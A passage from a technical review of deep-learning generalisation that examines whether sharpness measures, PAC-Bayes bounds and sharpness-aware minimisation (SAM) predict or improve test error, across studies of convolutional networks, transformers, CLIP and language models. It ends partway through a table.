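The highest sign-error is a strict score because adding environments can never lower it. Once it reaches 1 for every measure, it cannot be used to distinguish good measures from bad ones. Dziugaite and colleagues use the highest sign-error as a starting point for finding failures, and also report the 90th percentile, the level that a measure's sign-error doesn't exceed in 90% of environments. On SVHN alone, the 90th percentile was close to zero for many measures. When they pooled all the environments with the same change in depth or width, the highest sign-error for weight-proportional noise fell well below 1, which confirms that this measure failed completely only under particular combinations of settings.

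They also tried to predict the size of the gap with a straight-line function of each measure, chosen to minimise the largest error across environments. Many measures, including PAC-Bayes measures based on the noise level, predicted the gap better than a constant did. So the measures contain information about generalisation, even though none is reliable everywhere.

### Small changes in training

The tests so far check whether a measure changes when the gap does, but a measure can also fail by changing when the gap stays the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if small changes in training greatly alter its value or trend while the test error barely changes.

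Their clearest example is the path norm, a measure of weight size calculated by squaring every weight and passing an input of all ones through the network. It is invariant to rescaling and did fairly well in Jiang and colleagues' study, with an average of 0.311. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on growing subsets of FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was around 0.1 and rose and fell. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm returned to between 100,000 and a million, then fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

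Changing the learning rate also changed whether the path norm rose or fell as more random labels made the data harder. The two learning rates differed by a factor of ten with Adam and a hundred with momentum.

The PAC-Bayes measure with the origin as the reference point was less sensitive to training settings, but it did not reflect differences in test error between datasets. Zhang and Louis trained the same network with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors were clearly different, lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, but the measure had nearly the same value on all three.

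It also varied more with the optimiser than with the share of random labels. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam as that share increased, but stayed between 12 and 13 with momentum. A network trained with momentum on clean labels therefore scored much higher than one trained with Adam on heavily corrupted labels. All these values are above 1, so none gives an informative bound on the error rate.

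To compare measures on one scale, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair. They used three architectures, two datasets, seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table converts their median scores, which are logarithms, into factors.

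| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.00 |
| Full weight-proportional PAC-Bayes bound, origin | 1.09 |
| Inverse noise level, weight-proportional | 1.27 |
| Inverse noise level, equal for all weights | 1.52 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, origin | 1.68 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, initial weights | 2.62 |
| Path norm | 2.92 |

A measure can be stable without being useful. The number of weights is perfectly stable here because the comparisons keep the architecture fixed, so it can't predict any difference in generalisation. The full weight-proportional bound is probably stable largely because it adds a penalty for every weight, which also ruined its ranking when depth varied. For the PAC-Bayes bound, the typical factor is 1.68, so a difference of that size between two networks is weak evidence that they generalise differently. Anyone comparing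 two networks can estimate the equivalent factor for their own setting by training a few more networks with similar test error.

Some measures keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. With Adam, the PAC-Bayes measures rose slowly after training accuracy reached 100%, while with momentum they stayed flat. Jiang and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, which limits this drift, whereas comparing them after the same number of passes through the data does not.

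Zhang and Louis also studied networks whose output does not depend on the length of the weight vector. They proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate, and a matching adjustment to weight decay, gives the same function at every step as ordinary training but with longer weights. In experiments on MNIST, the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. If the network uses batch normalisation, folding it into the weights before computing the measures should remove this effect, so the result is a stronger argument for folding than against PAC-Bayes.

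### How much the fragility results count against sharpness

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should change with the optimiser, because different optimisers find different solutions. They agree when changing the optimiser affects predictions, and object only to large swings in the measure when test error and predictions stay much the same. However, their numerical score matches networks on test error alone. Two networks can each misclassify 8% of images but not the same ones, so some of the variation in the measure may reflect real differences between the functions the networks compute.

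The failure to distinguish datasets matters less when comparing networks trained on the same data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' rule against comparing sharpness across different loss surfaces already excludes comparisons between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The failure matters much more for the claim that a PAC-Bayes measure explains generalisation, since an explanation should account for why CIFAR-10 is harder. Zhang and Louis also did not test worst-case sharpness, so their results do not show whether the version with a weight-proportional radius, the best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study, is fragile.

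They recommend measuring functions instead of weights, and use a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020 as an example. Let P be the probability that a random function from the prior classifies all n training examples correctly. If ε is the true error of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, then with high probability

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1),

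where δ and γ are the failure probabilities for the draw of the training set and the draw of the function. With n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.01 and ln(1/P) = 1,000, the error is below 9.7%.

This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with the error as the training set grew. It also gave sensible values when Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of MNIST images for a fully connected network. Applying the same shuffle to every image, which leaves the task unchanged for such a network, kept the bound at 0.142. Shuffling the training and test images independently, which destroys the signal, raised it to 0.532, while the test error was about 0.5.

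The bound cannot replace a sharpness measure because it depends only on the architecture and the training data. It gives the same value to every network of one architecture trained on the same examples, whatever the batch size, learning rate or optimiser, and these are the networks people usually want a sharpness measure to rank. In practice, Zhang and Louis have to approximate P with a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks, which leaves out the features that a finite network learns during training.

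## Testing them on transformers, fine-tuned models and shifted test data

The networks in the previous section were mostly small convolutional ones, trained from scratch on small images. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness also predicts test error for transformers, for networks that start from pretrained weights, and for test data unlike the training data. In most of their comparisons it did not, and on shifted data the flatter networks often had higher test error.

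### Two hypotheses about one loss surface

They tested two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which would suggest a possible causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp networks do too. Kendall's tau alone is a poor test of the weak hypothesis, so it is also necessary to look at the flattest networks themselves. If the five flattest of 50 networks were also the five best, and sharpness were otherwise unrelated to error, tau would average only 0.18.

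They compare only networks with the same architecture and training examples. This rule follows from the usual intuition about flatness, which treats the test loss surface as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss surface, so the shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum. That argument applies to minima of a single surface, since different surfaces may shift by different amounts. The rule makes the test easier to pass than Jiang and colleagues' test, because sharpness does not have to account for depth or width, so a failure is stronger evidence against sharpness. The networks can still differ in how they were trained, including in data augmentation.

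The main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness over a box, where a radius of 0.002 lets each weight move by at most 0.2% of its own size. For the ImageNet and language experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 2,048 training examples in eight batches of 256, with 20 steps of Auto-PGD per batch. For average-case sharpness, they drew 100 random perturbations to the weights per batch. They computed both measures at several radii, with and without logit normalisation.

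### Results on ordinary test data

The table gives the range of tau between adaptive sharpness and test error across the radii tested. A positive value means that flatter networks tended to have lower error.

| Networks | Worst-case, normalised logits | Worst-case, ordinary logits | Average-case, normalised logits | Average-case, ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet from scratch | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
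| 54 vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| 50 BERT models, MNLI | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

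With 50 to 72 networks, tau for two unrelated rankings would fall within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time, so many of these values are consistent with no relationship.

The first group was trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. The 56 networks cover every combination of seven levels of augmentation, two of weight decay, two final learning rates, and training with or without dropout and stochastic depth, which skips layers at random. Test errors varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. At a radius of 0.002, worst-case sharpness had a tau of 0.08 with normalised logits and −0.42 without. Normalised sharpness clearly separated the networks trained with dropout and stochastic depth from the rest, but this split did not match the differences in test error.

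Average-case sharpness with normalised logits did much better on the same networks, ordering about 72% of pairs correctly. This was the only case in the ImageNet experiments where Andriushchenko and colleagues found that low sharpness indicated low test error, so their summary that no setting supports either hypothesis is slightly too strong for this measure. But for the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, tau was negative at every radius. Of the two groups, the networks pretrained on the larger dataset generalised better but had higher worst-case sharpness.

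CLIP is a network pretrained to match images with captions. The CLIP group is the original model and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, and no measure predicted their test error well. BERT is a pretrained language model, and MNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 50 BERT models differed only in random seed and had very similar errors on MNLI, so the BERT row is a weak test of any measure.

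Sharpness could have failed in these experiments because of the transformer architecture, the larger datasets, or training that stopped far from a minimum. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the use of SAM, data augmentation and mixup (training on blends of two images).

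For the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, but not across those groups. At the smallest radius, worst-case sharpness had an overall tau of 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. The lack of correlation across groups may help explain why Jiang and colleagues, who left out augmentation, found more encouraging results. The vision transformers showed no consistent correlation even within groups, and many had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. The flattest transformers did not generalise best under any measure. Small images and nearly complete training were therefore not enough to make sharpness predictive.

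### Shifted test data

If the loss at a flat minimum stays low when the loss surface shifts, flatness should help most when the test data differ from the training data. The fine-tuned CLIP models are a good test of this because several datasets contain ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-A has photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and ObjectNet has objects in unusual positions. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample from nearly the same source as ImageNet. The worst-case columns use a radius of 0.002.

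| Test set | Worst-case, normalised logits | Worst-case, ordinary logits | Average-case, ordinary logits, smallest radius | Average-case, ordinary logits, largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.62 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.21 |
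| ObjectNet | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.08 |

A tau of −0.58 means the flatter model had the higher error in 79% of pairs. The negative correlations shrink or disappear for average-case sharpness at the largest radius, so they too depend on the measure.

For the 56 vision transformers trained from scratch, the sign of the correlation depended on the sharpness measure, as it did on ordinary test data. On the four most shifted datasets, tau ranged from −0.45 to −0.20 for worst-case sharpness with ordinary logits, and from 0.29 to 0.43 for average-case sharpness with normalised logits. Even so, some of the flattest networks had high errors on those datasets, which is evidence against the weak hypothesis.

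The BERT models' performance varied far more on HANS, which tests whether language models rely on shortcuts such as shared words, than on MNLI. Their errors on one part of HANS ranged from about 45% to 95%. Worst-case sharpness still had a tau of only −0.24 to −0.09 on that part, while average-case sharpness reached −0.58 at one radius.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) later averaged the weights of original and fine-tuned CLIP models in different proportions. The sharpness of the whole network again did not predict performance on shifted data, but the sharpness of individual layers reflected how well the averaged models generalised. The analysis covered only four CLIP models, two where averaging worked well and two where it failed, so layer-level sharpness is promising but not yet an established measure.

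Flatter networks can also do better on shifted data. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that sharpness correlated positively with error on several test sets of faked speech that the detectors had not seen in training, though the strength of the correlation varied between sets. Some of the detectors were trained with SAM and were generally flatter, so the training method may account for part of the correlation.

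### The learning rate behind both signs

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks trained at higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, both on CIFAR-10 and among the fine-tuned CLIP models. Whether sharpness predicts test error therefore depends on how the learning rate affects test error.

When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often makes it both flatter and better at generalising, so flatter networks tend to generalise better. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a high learning rate changes the pretrained features more. CLIP learned those features from a far larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet, and they help on shifted data such as sketches and paintings. A high learning rate therefore produces a network that is flat but does worse on shifted data. The correlation between sharpness and error changes sign, even if the learning rate affects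 sharpness in the same way in both cases.

Batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay also help determine the amount of random noise in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that studies often vary these settings separately, although the settings reflect essentially the same trend. The worst-case radius measure in Jiang and colleagues' study did well on batch size, learning rate and weight decay, but these three successes may partly reflect the same effect.

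Other training choices can also reverse the expected relationship between flatness and generalisation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation, calibration and robustness. In simpler two-class experiments, a tighter class boundary could raise sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly, so a sharp minimum may be necessary when the function has to change quickly.

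### A model in which the right answer is known

To see why no single measure works everywhere, Andriushchenko and colleagues used the diagonal linear networks described earlier, whose coefficients are the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With standardised inputs and a perfect fit, the Hessian splits into one two-by-two block per coefficient, with diagonal entries vᵢ² and uᵢ² and off-diagonal entries uᵢvᵢ. The trace is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all coefficients, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for any one coefficient, so both depend on how each coefficient is split between its two weights.

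Scaling the disturbances removes this dependence, but different scalings give different measures:

- If the disturbance to uᵢ is proportional to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and the disturbance to vᵢ to the inverse, both diagonal entries become |βᵢ|. This gives the earlier result, in which average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients.
- If each disturbance is proportional to the size of its weight, as in the transformer experiments, both diagonal entries become βᵢ². Average-case sharpness is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients.

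For the earlier pair of networks, with coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the second network is flatter on average under the first scaling. It is sharper under the second scaling, because the sums of squares are 4 and 9. The two measures disagree even though both are adaptive, average-case and unaffected by rescaling. The true coefficients determine which measure is the better guide.

A smaller example shows that the training data cannot determine the choice. Suppose there are three inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a single training example in which all three are 1 and the label is 1. Networks with coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1) both fit it perfectly. If u and v are equal in size for each coefficient, the second network is three times as sharp by the trace, the largest eigenvalue and both adaptive versions. If the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0), the flatter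 network has no error on new data, and the sharper one has a mean squared error of 2. If the true coefficients are (1, 1, −1), the errors swap. The training example and every sharpness value are the same in both cases, so preferring the flatter network is correct only if the true relationship is simple in the way that lowers the measure.

### Pretraining language models

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text and there is little generalisation gap to predict. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how sharpness relates to the loss itself, or to what happens when the models are fine-tuned.

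Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue in models with 93 and 170 million weights. It was very high after the first update and then fell quickly, whereas earlier studies of small networks usually found that curvature rises early in training. Later in training, batches of 0.49 million tokens gave wider minima than batches of 7.8 million. Their theory predicts that noisier training finds flatter regions but less noisy training reaches a lower loss. If so, the flattest pretrained model will often not have the lowest loss.

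Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found this pattern at a larger scale. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Compared with the best decaying schedule, keeping the rate constant raised validation loss by 0.071 for a model with one billion weights and by 0.127 for one with eight billion. But after fine-tuning, the constant-rate models scored higher on average than the best models trained with a decaying rate, by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger.

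Yano and colleagues found that the Hessian trace of the one-billion-weight models was two to three times as high with a decaying learning rate. Across the learning-rate schedules, the trace had a linear correlation of −0.709 with the score after fine-tuning, so flatter models tended to do better. But the main comparison has only seven schedules, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. They acknowledge that the sample is limited. The learning rate is also a confounder, because it was the only thing they varied. The flattest model had the highest pretraining loss and the best score after fine-tuning, so whether flatness goes with better or worse performance depends on which of the two is being predicted.

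Lower curvature does not guarantee a better language model. According to *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), language models trained with standard SAM had a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue and trace than those trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser, but did not show the expected gain in performance.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, question whether the sharpness of a single point can be enough. At a high learning rate, training may keep moving around a set of weight settings instead of converging to one. In a direction with curvature a, each step of size η multiplies a small difference in the weights by |1 − ηa|, so differences grow in some directions and shrink in others. They bound the worst generalisation gap over the set with a quantity built from these growth and shrinkage rates, which depends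 on all the eigenvalues. They tested it on small fully connected networks and on GPT-2, an early language model.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning moves the weights away from a point where the pretraining loss was low, and the model can lose abilities as a result. Sharpness should matter directly here. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the approximate rise in pretraining loss as

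½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction moved).

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2 in a direction with a curvature of 0.1, the pretraining loss rises by about 0.2. This increase is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance.

On models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned to write code, the formula usually overestimated the loss, especially after long pretraining or with a high fine-tuning rate, so it worked as a rough upper limit. Curvature in the fine-tuning direction grew with the amount of pretraining text. It was lower for models pretrained with SAM or at a higher peak learning rate, and these models forgot less. The main experiments used models with 20 to 150 million weights. In a one-billion-weight model, using SAM late in training reduced forgetting on three fine-tuning datasets but not on a fourth, made up of music data. The fine-tuning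 direction is known only after fine-tuning, so this curvature can explain forgetting but can't be used to predict it from the pretrained model alone.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, used a measure that doesn't require the direction. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and computed the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. They applied it to saved versions of five language models, the largest with eight billion weights. In the two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. For one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causation. The noise was not scaled to the weights, so a change in weight size during training could account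 for part of the rise in sharpness.

These results need not contradict those for CLIP, where flatter models did worse on shifted data, because the two kinds of study measure sharpness at different stages. The CLIP studies measured it after fine-tuning, when a flat model was often one whose pretrained features had been damaged by a high learning rate during fine-tuning. The language-model studies measured it before fine-tuning, when a flat model was one whose loss rose little when its weights moved. Rofin and colleagues recommend a low learning rate for fine-tuning and a high one for pretraining, which fits both findings. Forgetting is a rise in loss when the weights move, which is almost the definition of sharpness, so the forgetting results support the original claim about generalisation less than they seem to.

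Fine-tuning sometimes works better when the model moves away from the pretrained minimum. Kalra and colleagues extended their critical sharpness to measure the curvature of the pretraining loss along the updates made for a new task. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved when the learning rate was high enough for the model to leave the region around the pretrained minimum, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were better when it stayed inside.

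*TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how fine-tuning will turn out partly from the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, measured after a short trial run. It reports that this measure reliably separated datasets on which models generalised well from those they overfitted. But each dataset has its own loss surface, so the comparison breaks Andriushchenko and colleagues' rule, and the measure may reflect the difficulty of the data rather than the quality of the minimum. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely studied the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a very common way to fine-tune language models.

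### What nobody has tested for PAC-Bayes

None of these studies ranks large models by a full PAC-Bayes measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested average-case sharpness, which corresponds to one part of such a measure (the average rise in loss under noise) but omits the distance from a reference point. Their results therefore cannot show whether a full PAC-Bayes measure would fail in the same way.

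The existing bounds for large models provide guarantees about generalization rather than tests of how well sharpness measures rank models. Most of them, including those that *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes for models with billions of weights, are compression bounds of the kind covered earlier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a bound based on a Gaussian prior for LoRA fine-tuning of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but this bound relies on the observation that about 50 directions contain nearly all the curvature.

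The closest evidence comes from combining sharpness with a second measure. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* tests only whether a network that is lower on both sharpness and complexity has the smaller generalisation gap, without using the PAC-Bayes formula. It tries 16 pairs of measures on several architectures, optimisers and datasets. Suitable pairs did well in most settings, particularly when the disturbances were large, but some settings remained unexplained. The size of the disturbance usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. Measuring complexity from the network's outputs was more reliable than measuring it from the weights.

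The 72 CLIP models would be well suited to testing a full PAC-Bayes measure, because the original CLIP weights are a natural reference point and the distance from them is easy to compute. A high learning rate during fine-tuning probably lowers the sharpness term but raises the distance term, so the full measure might rank the models correctly on shifted data where sharpness alone ranks them incorrectly. The PAC-Bayes theorem would not explain that result, because it covers only new data from the same source as the training data.

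## Whether lowering sharpness improves generalisation: training experiments and proofs

The correlations in the last two sections may come from the learning rate, data augmentation or another setting that affects both sharpness and test error. Lowering sharpness while keeping those settings fixed is a better test of whether flatness helps. But any method that lowers sharpness also changes the path the weights take during training, and perhaps their size or the features the network relies on, so a lower test error could have another cause. Proofs can avoid this problem by covering every network that fits the training data, but so far they have done this only for very simple networks.

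### SAM's two-step update

SAM, the training method of Foret and colleagues, works in two steps for each batch:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights w, and move a distance ρ uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖. This is approximately the worst point in a ball of radius ρ.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w, and use this second gradient for an ordinary downhill update.

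Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one.

For small ρ, the second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of the batch loss. This is the gradient of the sum of the batch loss and ρ‖g‖, so SAM in effect penalises the length of the batch gradient. In the one-weight valley ½aw², that length is a|w|, so the penalty is larger in a steeper valley at the same distance from the minimum.

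SAM saves computation by ignoring how the uphill shift depends on w and by taking only one uphill step. When Foret and colleagues restored the ignored terms for a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10, test error rose, and they could not explain why. With five uphill steps instead of one, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 2.26 instead of 0.17, so the search was finding points with much higher loss. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% either way. If SAM worked only by lowering the worst loss in the ball, a better search should have reduced test error.

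### From an average over noise to a maximum

Foret and colleagues derived SAM's objective from a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network with k weights, n training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights, and centre the prior on the origin. Choosing the prior's variance from a list fixed in advance gives a KL divergence of about ½k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)). The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the noisy network's average true loss.
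2. Assume that the noise does not lower the true loss on average. The bound then also covers the trained network itself.
3. Replace the average training loss over the noise with the highest training loss in a ball of radius ρ. This is the same move as in the worst-case bound derived earlier, with a ball instead of a box and a failure probability of 1/√n.

The third step turns an average into a maximum. The result is

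true loss ≤ highest training loss within ρ of w + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

where h increases with the length of the weight vector. Foret and colleagues then replace h with λ‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay, because the exact form of h depends heavily on details of the proof. SAM minimises the worst-case loss and this penalty together.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything about a real network. The h term is at least √(k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²)/(4n)). With k = 10 million weights, n = 50,000 training examples and ρ = 0.05, the default Foret and colleagues recommend, this term exceeds 1 once the weight vector is longer than about 0.007. Trained networks have weight vectors thousands of times longer.

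The derivation also gives no reason to prefer the maximum, which again only loosens the bound. If the derivation stopped after its second step, it would suggest training with random noise, but in Foret and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, worst-case shifts gave higher test accuracy than random shifts of fixed length. Bounds of this kind are SAM's only formal justification, and *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) concludes that they cannot explain its success.

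### How much SAM improves accuracy

The case for SAM is therefore mainly experimental. The table gives test errors from Foret and colleagues, who allowed the baselines up to twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's extra gradient computations.

| Network and data | Error with SAM | Error without SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, strong augmentation | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, strong augmentation | 12.8% | 16.1% |
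| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100, strong augmentation | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 18.5% | 20.3% |

SAM helped in every row, but much less for the PyramidNet that already had strong augmentation and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs layers during training. SAM's gains in fine-tuning were also modest. It reduced the ImageNet error of EfficientNet-L2, a large pretrained image classifier, from 11.8% to 11.39%.

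SAM's largest gains came when many of the training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a ResNet-32 reached 77.9% accuracy on clean test images with SAM and 26.2% with ordinary training. Mixup, which needs less computation than SAM, reached 70.2%.

In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 1.0 with SAM and 24 without. So SAM lowers both curvature and test error, but this alone does not establish that the lower curvature causes the lower error.

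### Lower curvature without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for changes to training under which the maximum Hessian eigenvalue and generalisation do not change together. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with small batches of 100 images and large batches of 5,000. In the learning-rate and SAM experiments, they used no batch normalisation and stopped training at 99% training accuracy.

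| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | Falls | Stays the same |
| Larger SAM radius, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, large batches | Falls | Does not improve, and can fall |
| Excessive dropout | Falls | Falls |
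| Batch normalisation, large batches and high learning rate | Does not consistently fall | Rises |

If lowering the largest eigenvalue were enough to improve generalisation, it should do so at both batch sizes. A simple explanation for the large-batch result for learning rates is that the eigenvalue stays near 2 divided by the learning rate whether or not the network generalises better. Kaur and colleagues say their conclusion about the largest eigenvalue need not hold for other measures, such as the trace.

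SAM's failure with large batches is a problem for its derivation, which uses a single worst-case shift of the weights for the whole training set. In practice, SAM computes a separate shift for each batch or part of a batch. Foret and colleagues found that a small ResNet usually generalised better when each shift was computed from fewer examples. Sharpness measured on smaller groups of examples also predicted the generalisation gap better. A possible reason is that large-batch gradients are close to zero near a minimum, which leaves SAM little to penalise, while small-batch gradients can still be large.

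*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* points out that even sharpness measured over small groups of examples does not always separate good minima from bad ones. For a linear classifier and a single example x, the worst weight change of length ρ lowers the margin by ρ‖x‖, whatever the weights are.

Weight decay can improve generalisation while making the solution sharper. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that this should happen under cross-entropy loss, because smaller weights are associated with larger second derivatives once the loss is low. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100, with models from logistic regression to wide residual networks, confirmed this effect.

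SAM can also change which features a network uses. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied the diagonal linear networks described earlier, which have two weights for each feature. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and a positive label. Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature. The cube version of SAM lowers every positive weight by ρ before computing the gradient. If ρ is 1 and both weights for the larger feature start at 0.8, the shifted weights are −0.2. The gradient there has the opposite sign, so training shrinks these two weights to zero. If the weights for the smaller feature start at 1.2, the network ends up relying on that feature alone. The usual ball version ends where gradient descent does, but can rely on smaller features early in training. These changes could raise or lower test error, so a gain from SAM need not come from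 flatness.

### When the flattest networks generalise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest network that fits the training data must generalise. Each input in their problem is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They used networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on squared loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Their experiments used d = 30, 100 training examples and SAM with one example per batch.

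| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Each proof has its own conditions:

- **No bias.** The number of training examples n must grow slightly faster than d. The expected squared error is then at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a low trace keeps the weights small in a suitable sense, and that small weights limit how complex the function can be.
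- **Batch normalisation.** The simplified version does not subtract the mean. The training set must contain all four combinations of the first two inputs for each chosen setting of the others, and those settings must vary in every direction. SAM generalised in the experiments even without this condition.
- **Bias or layer normalisation.** Every training input must be a corner of the smallest convex region that contains them all. Some flattest solution then memorises the training set, although another flattest solution generalises perfectly.

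In the network with a bias term, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalised much worse. In the network with layer normalisation, SAM's solution generalised almost perfectly, although the theory allows equally flat solutions that fail to generalise. Wen and colleagues do not prove why SAM found one that generalises. Their experiments show only that something besides low sharpness must have led to it.

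### Two equally flat networks

A memorising network can be as flat as a generalising one. Suppose a network with a bias has 30 inputs and fits 100 examples perfectly. The trace is then twice the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. If each example activates a single hidden unit, which outputs h and has an outgoing weight of 1/h or −1/h, the squared length of the gradient is h² + 31/h². The 31 is the squared length of the input plus 1 for the bias. The minimum of this expression is 2√31, or about 11.1, which gives a trace of about 22.3. Wen and colleagues prove that no network that fits the data has a lower trace.

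A network with 100 hidden units, each responding to one training example, reaches this limit, and so does a network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. The first outputs zero for all but 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs, while the second gets every input right. Their traces are equal because the trace depends on how strongly each example activates its unit, not on how many examples share that unit.

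Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, analyses nearly the same pair of networks and proves that the length of the weight vector can separate them. Applied to this example, with the training examples divided evenly among the four combinations, the construction gives:

| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
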